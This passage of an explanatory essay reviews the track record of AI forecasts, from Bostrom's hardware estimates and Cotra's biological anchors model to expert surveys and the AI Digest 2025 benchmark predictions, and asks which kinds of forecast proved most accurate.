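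Both hardware forecasts were right. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. But the postscript also raised the possible requirement, because a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue in much greater detail implied that a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^19.

Bostrom firmly supported the hardware explanation. He wrote that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s because computers were too weak, and that this obstacle would soon disappear. For the software, he proposed copying the brain's methods of learning, and made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand them well enough by 2012. By 2005, hardware had reached the lower limit of his estimate, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

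Bostrom was right that faster computers would matter, but he also dismissed the training method that later worked. He wrote that backpropagation suited networks of up to a few thousand cells but "doesn't scale well". AlexNet used it in 2012, and language models with hundreds of billions of parameters still do.

According to its abstract, Bostrom's paper outlines the case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. In 2008 Bostrom explained that he had presented only one side of the argument and personally thought superhuman AI had less than a 50% chance of arriving by that date.

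### Cotra's estimate of training

Later forecasters tried to account for the computing power needed for training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when developers would be able to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, her method treats compute as a key bottleneck.

Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology. In some, she started with the speed of the brain and assumed that a program would need more training to learn tasks that take longer to complete. In the most extreme, she added up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, more than 90% of which took place in tiny worms called nematodes.

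She then estimated how quickly developers would close the gap. Effective compute combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the methods, so a method that is twice as efficient counts as twice as much compute. If transformative AI needs *R* times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, it arrives in

log *R* / log *g* years.

In Cotra's full model, the growth rates could change over time, and she gave each comparison a weight. *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median ranged from 2040 under her most aggressive assumptions to 2090 under her most conservative ones.

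Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner, argued in 2021 that comparing computers with the brain could not show when AI would arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use electricity so differently. He thought they used computation just as differently. The compute AI requires also falls as researchers learn more. Nobody knows how much was needed at first or how quickly that amount is falling, and the brain provides only one figure, for a very different design.

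A comment by the reader David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422*, supports this objection. Cotra estimated that the programs of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than a brain. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that she had based this partly on comparisons of other machines with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provided little information about the AI methods of 2020.

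### What went wrong with Cotra's estimate?

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since. Its figures also cover a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's work to include AI's contribution to AI research.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
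| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the yearly growth in compute itself, about 2.8-fold expected and 3.6-fold observed. Cotra and Davidson were therefore fairly close on hardware and spending, and most of the error came from underestimating how much methods would improve. If transformative AI needed 10^12 times the effective compute of 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

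Cotra had based her estimate of how fast methods improve mainly on the study in which the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered the rate because she suspected that progress would be slower on a broad, difficult goal than on a narrow test. The opposite happened, perhaps because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements in recognising images. Even 68% would have been far below the 200% that Alexander reports. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

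Compute may still have been important despite this error. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the efficiency gain depended on the growth in compute.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with the later figures. The correction to growth may explain only part of that change. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 update of Davidson's model, starts from a date of 2040 for full automation of the economy and makes two changes. The first, faster growth, moves the date to late 2034 on its own. The second, an assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, moves it to 2032 on its own. Together they give late 2028, and the average across several scenarios is about 2030. The 2.5% figure is a guess that, according to the update, is hard to support with data. In the most aggressive scenario, full automation arrives in 2026,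 which has not happened.

Alexander considers Cotra's date of around 2050 no longer plausible, but he is comparing it with other people's current forecasts, which can change quickly. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's model gave 2027 or 2028 as the median date for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. By December its new model gave 2032, partly because the old one had a bug. Cotra's assumptions about growth were wrong, but no one can know whether her date was wrong until transformative AI arrives or 2052 passes.

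Critics also disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that his forecast was much better than Cotra's, and that her model missed a new source of progress. Her forecast was based on training compute, so it left out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they run. Alexander thinks this change was too small to matter much across a gap of twelve powers of ten. Yudkowsky's objection to the method seems sound, since no comparison with biology could have supplied the growth rate that mattered most, but his own expectation of an earlier date remains untested.

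### Forecasts that were too slow

Surveys of AI researchers have generally given later dates for advanced AI than individual enthusiasts have. Epoch AI lists a median of 2059 for a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. It also lists 2043 for Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, and 2039 for users of the forecasting website Metaculus. The three forecasts used different definitions of advanced AI.

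These surveys are hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through.

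Forecasts about particular tests are easier to check. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. At the time, the best program scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the best score by then was 50.3%. They had not expected a program to pass 50% until 2025.

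In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved that score in July 2025. This result alone does not prove that the forecasters were careless, but both groups also underestimated AI scores on several other tests.

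A larger survey around the start of 2025 produced more accurate forecasts. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
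| AI research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

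The second figures in the software and mathematics rows are scores from o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was running. Some participants therefore had much better information than others.

The forecasters were nearly right about two of the five tests, somewhat too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about the other two. Some thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores in cybersecurity, because this would suggest that their models were dangerous. The revenue forecast was the largest underestimate. It started from an outdated figure, but even tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given a forecast of only $19 billion.

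The participants were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this sooner predicted higher scores, but they were no more accurate than the rest.

Scores can also change so quickly that percentage points are an unfair measure of a forecast's accuracy. When Epoch AI added a harder set of problems to FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The technology news site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. Someone who had predicted that result for September 2027 would have been only a year out, but might have expected a very low score in 2026. Measuring how many years early or late a forecast was is therefore more useful than measuring how many points it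 missed by.

### Which kinds of forecast did best?

The most accurate forecasts extended a recent trend in something people were already measuring. But the successes in the AI Digest survey cover only a few tests, one year and one group of volunteers. Steinhardt's forecasters also looked less than a year ahead and were badly wrong, so a short period does not guarantee accuracy.

Moravec and Bostrom correctly predicted hardware 7 to 27 years ahead, which is more impressive. But all three of their successful dates depended on computing continuing to get cheaper at roughly its historical rate, so they are closer to one successful prediction than to three independent ones.

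There is much less evidence that anyone can turn a hardware forecast into a date for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project thinks comparisons with the brain have a surprisingly good record, and cites Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive by 2029. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given it an even chance of arriving by 2028 since 2001. Those dates seem more reasonable now than they did to most people at the time. But Moravec's date, 2010, passed without human-level AI, and the other two have not arrived. People also remember Kurzweil and Legg partly because their dates still look plausible, and pay less attention to forecasters who used similar arguments but chose worse dates.

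Cotra came third of 421 participants in the AI Digest survey. That is only one person's result in one year, but it suggests that the problems with her 2020 estimate did not come from a general inability to forecast AI. In the survey she predicted measured quantities one year ahead, whereas in 2020 she had to estimate how much computation an unknown program would need and how quickly researchers would improve it over several decades.
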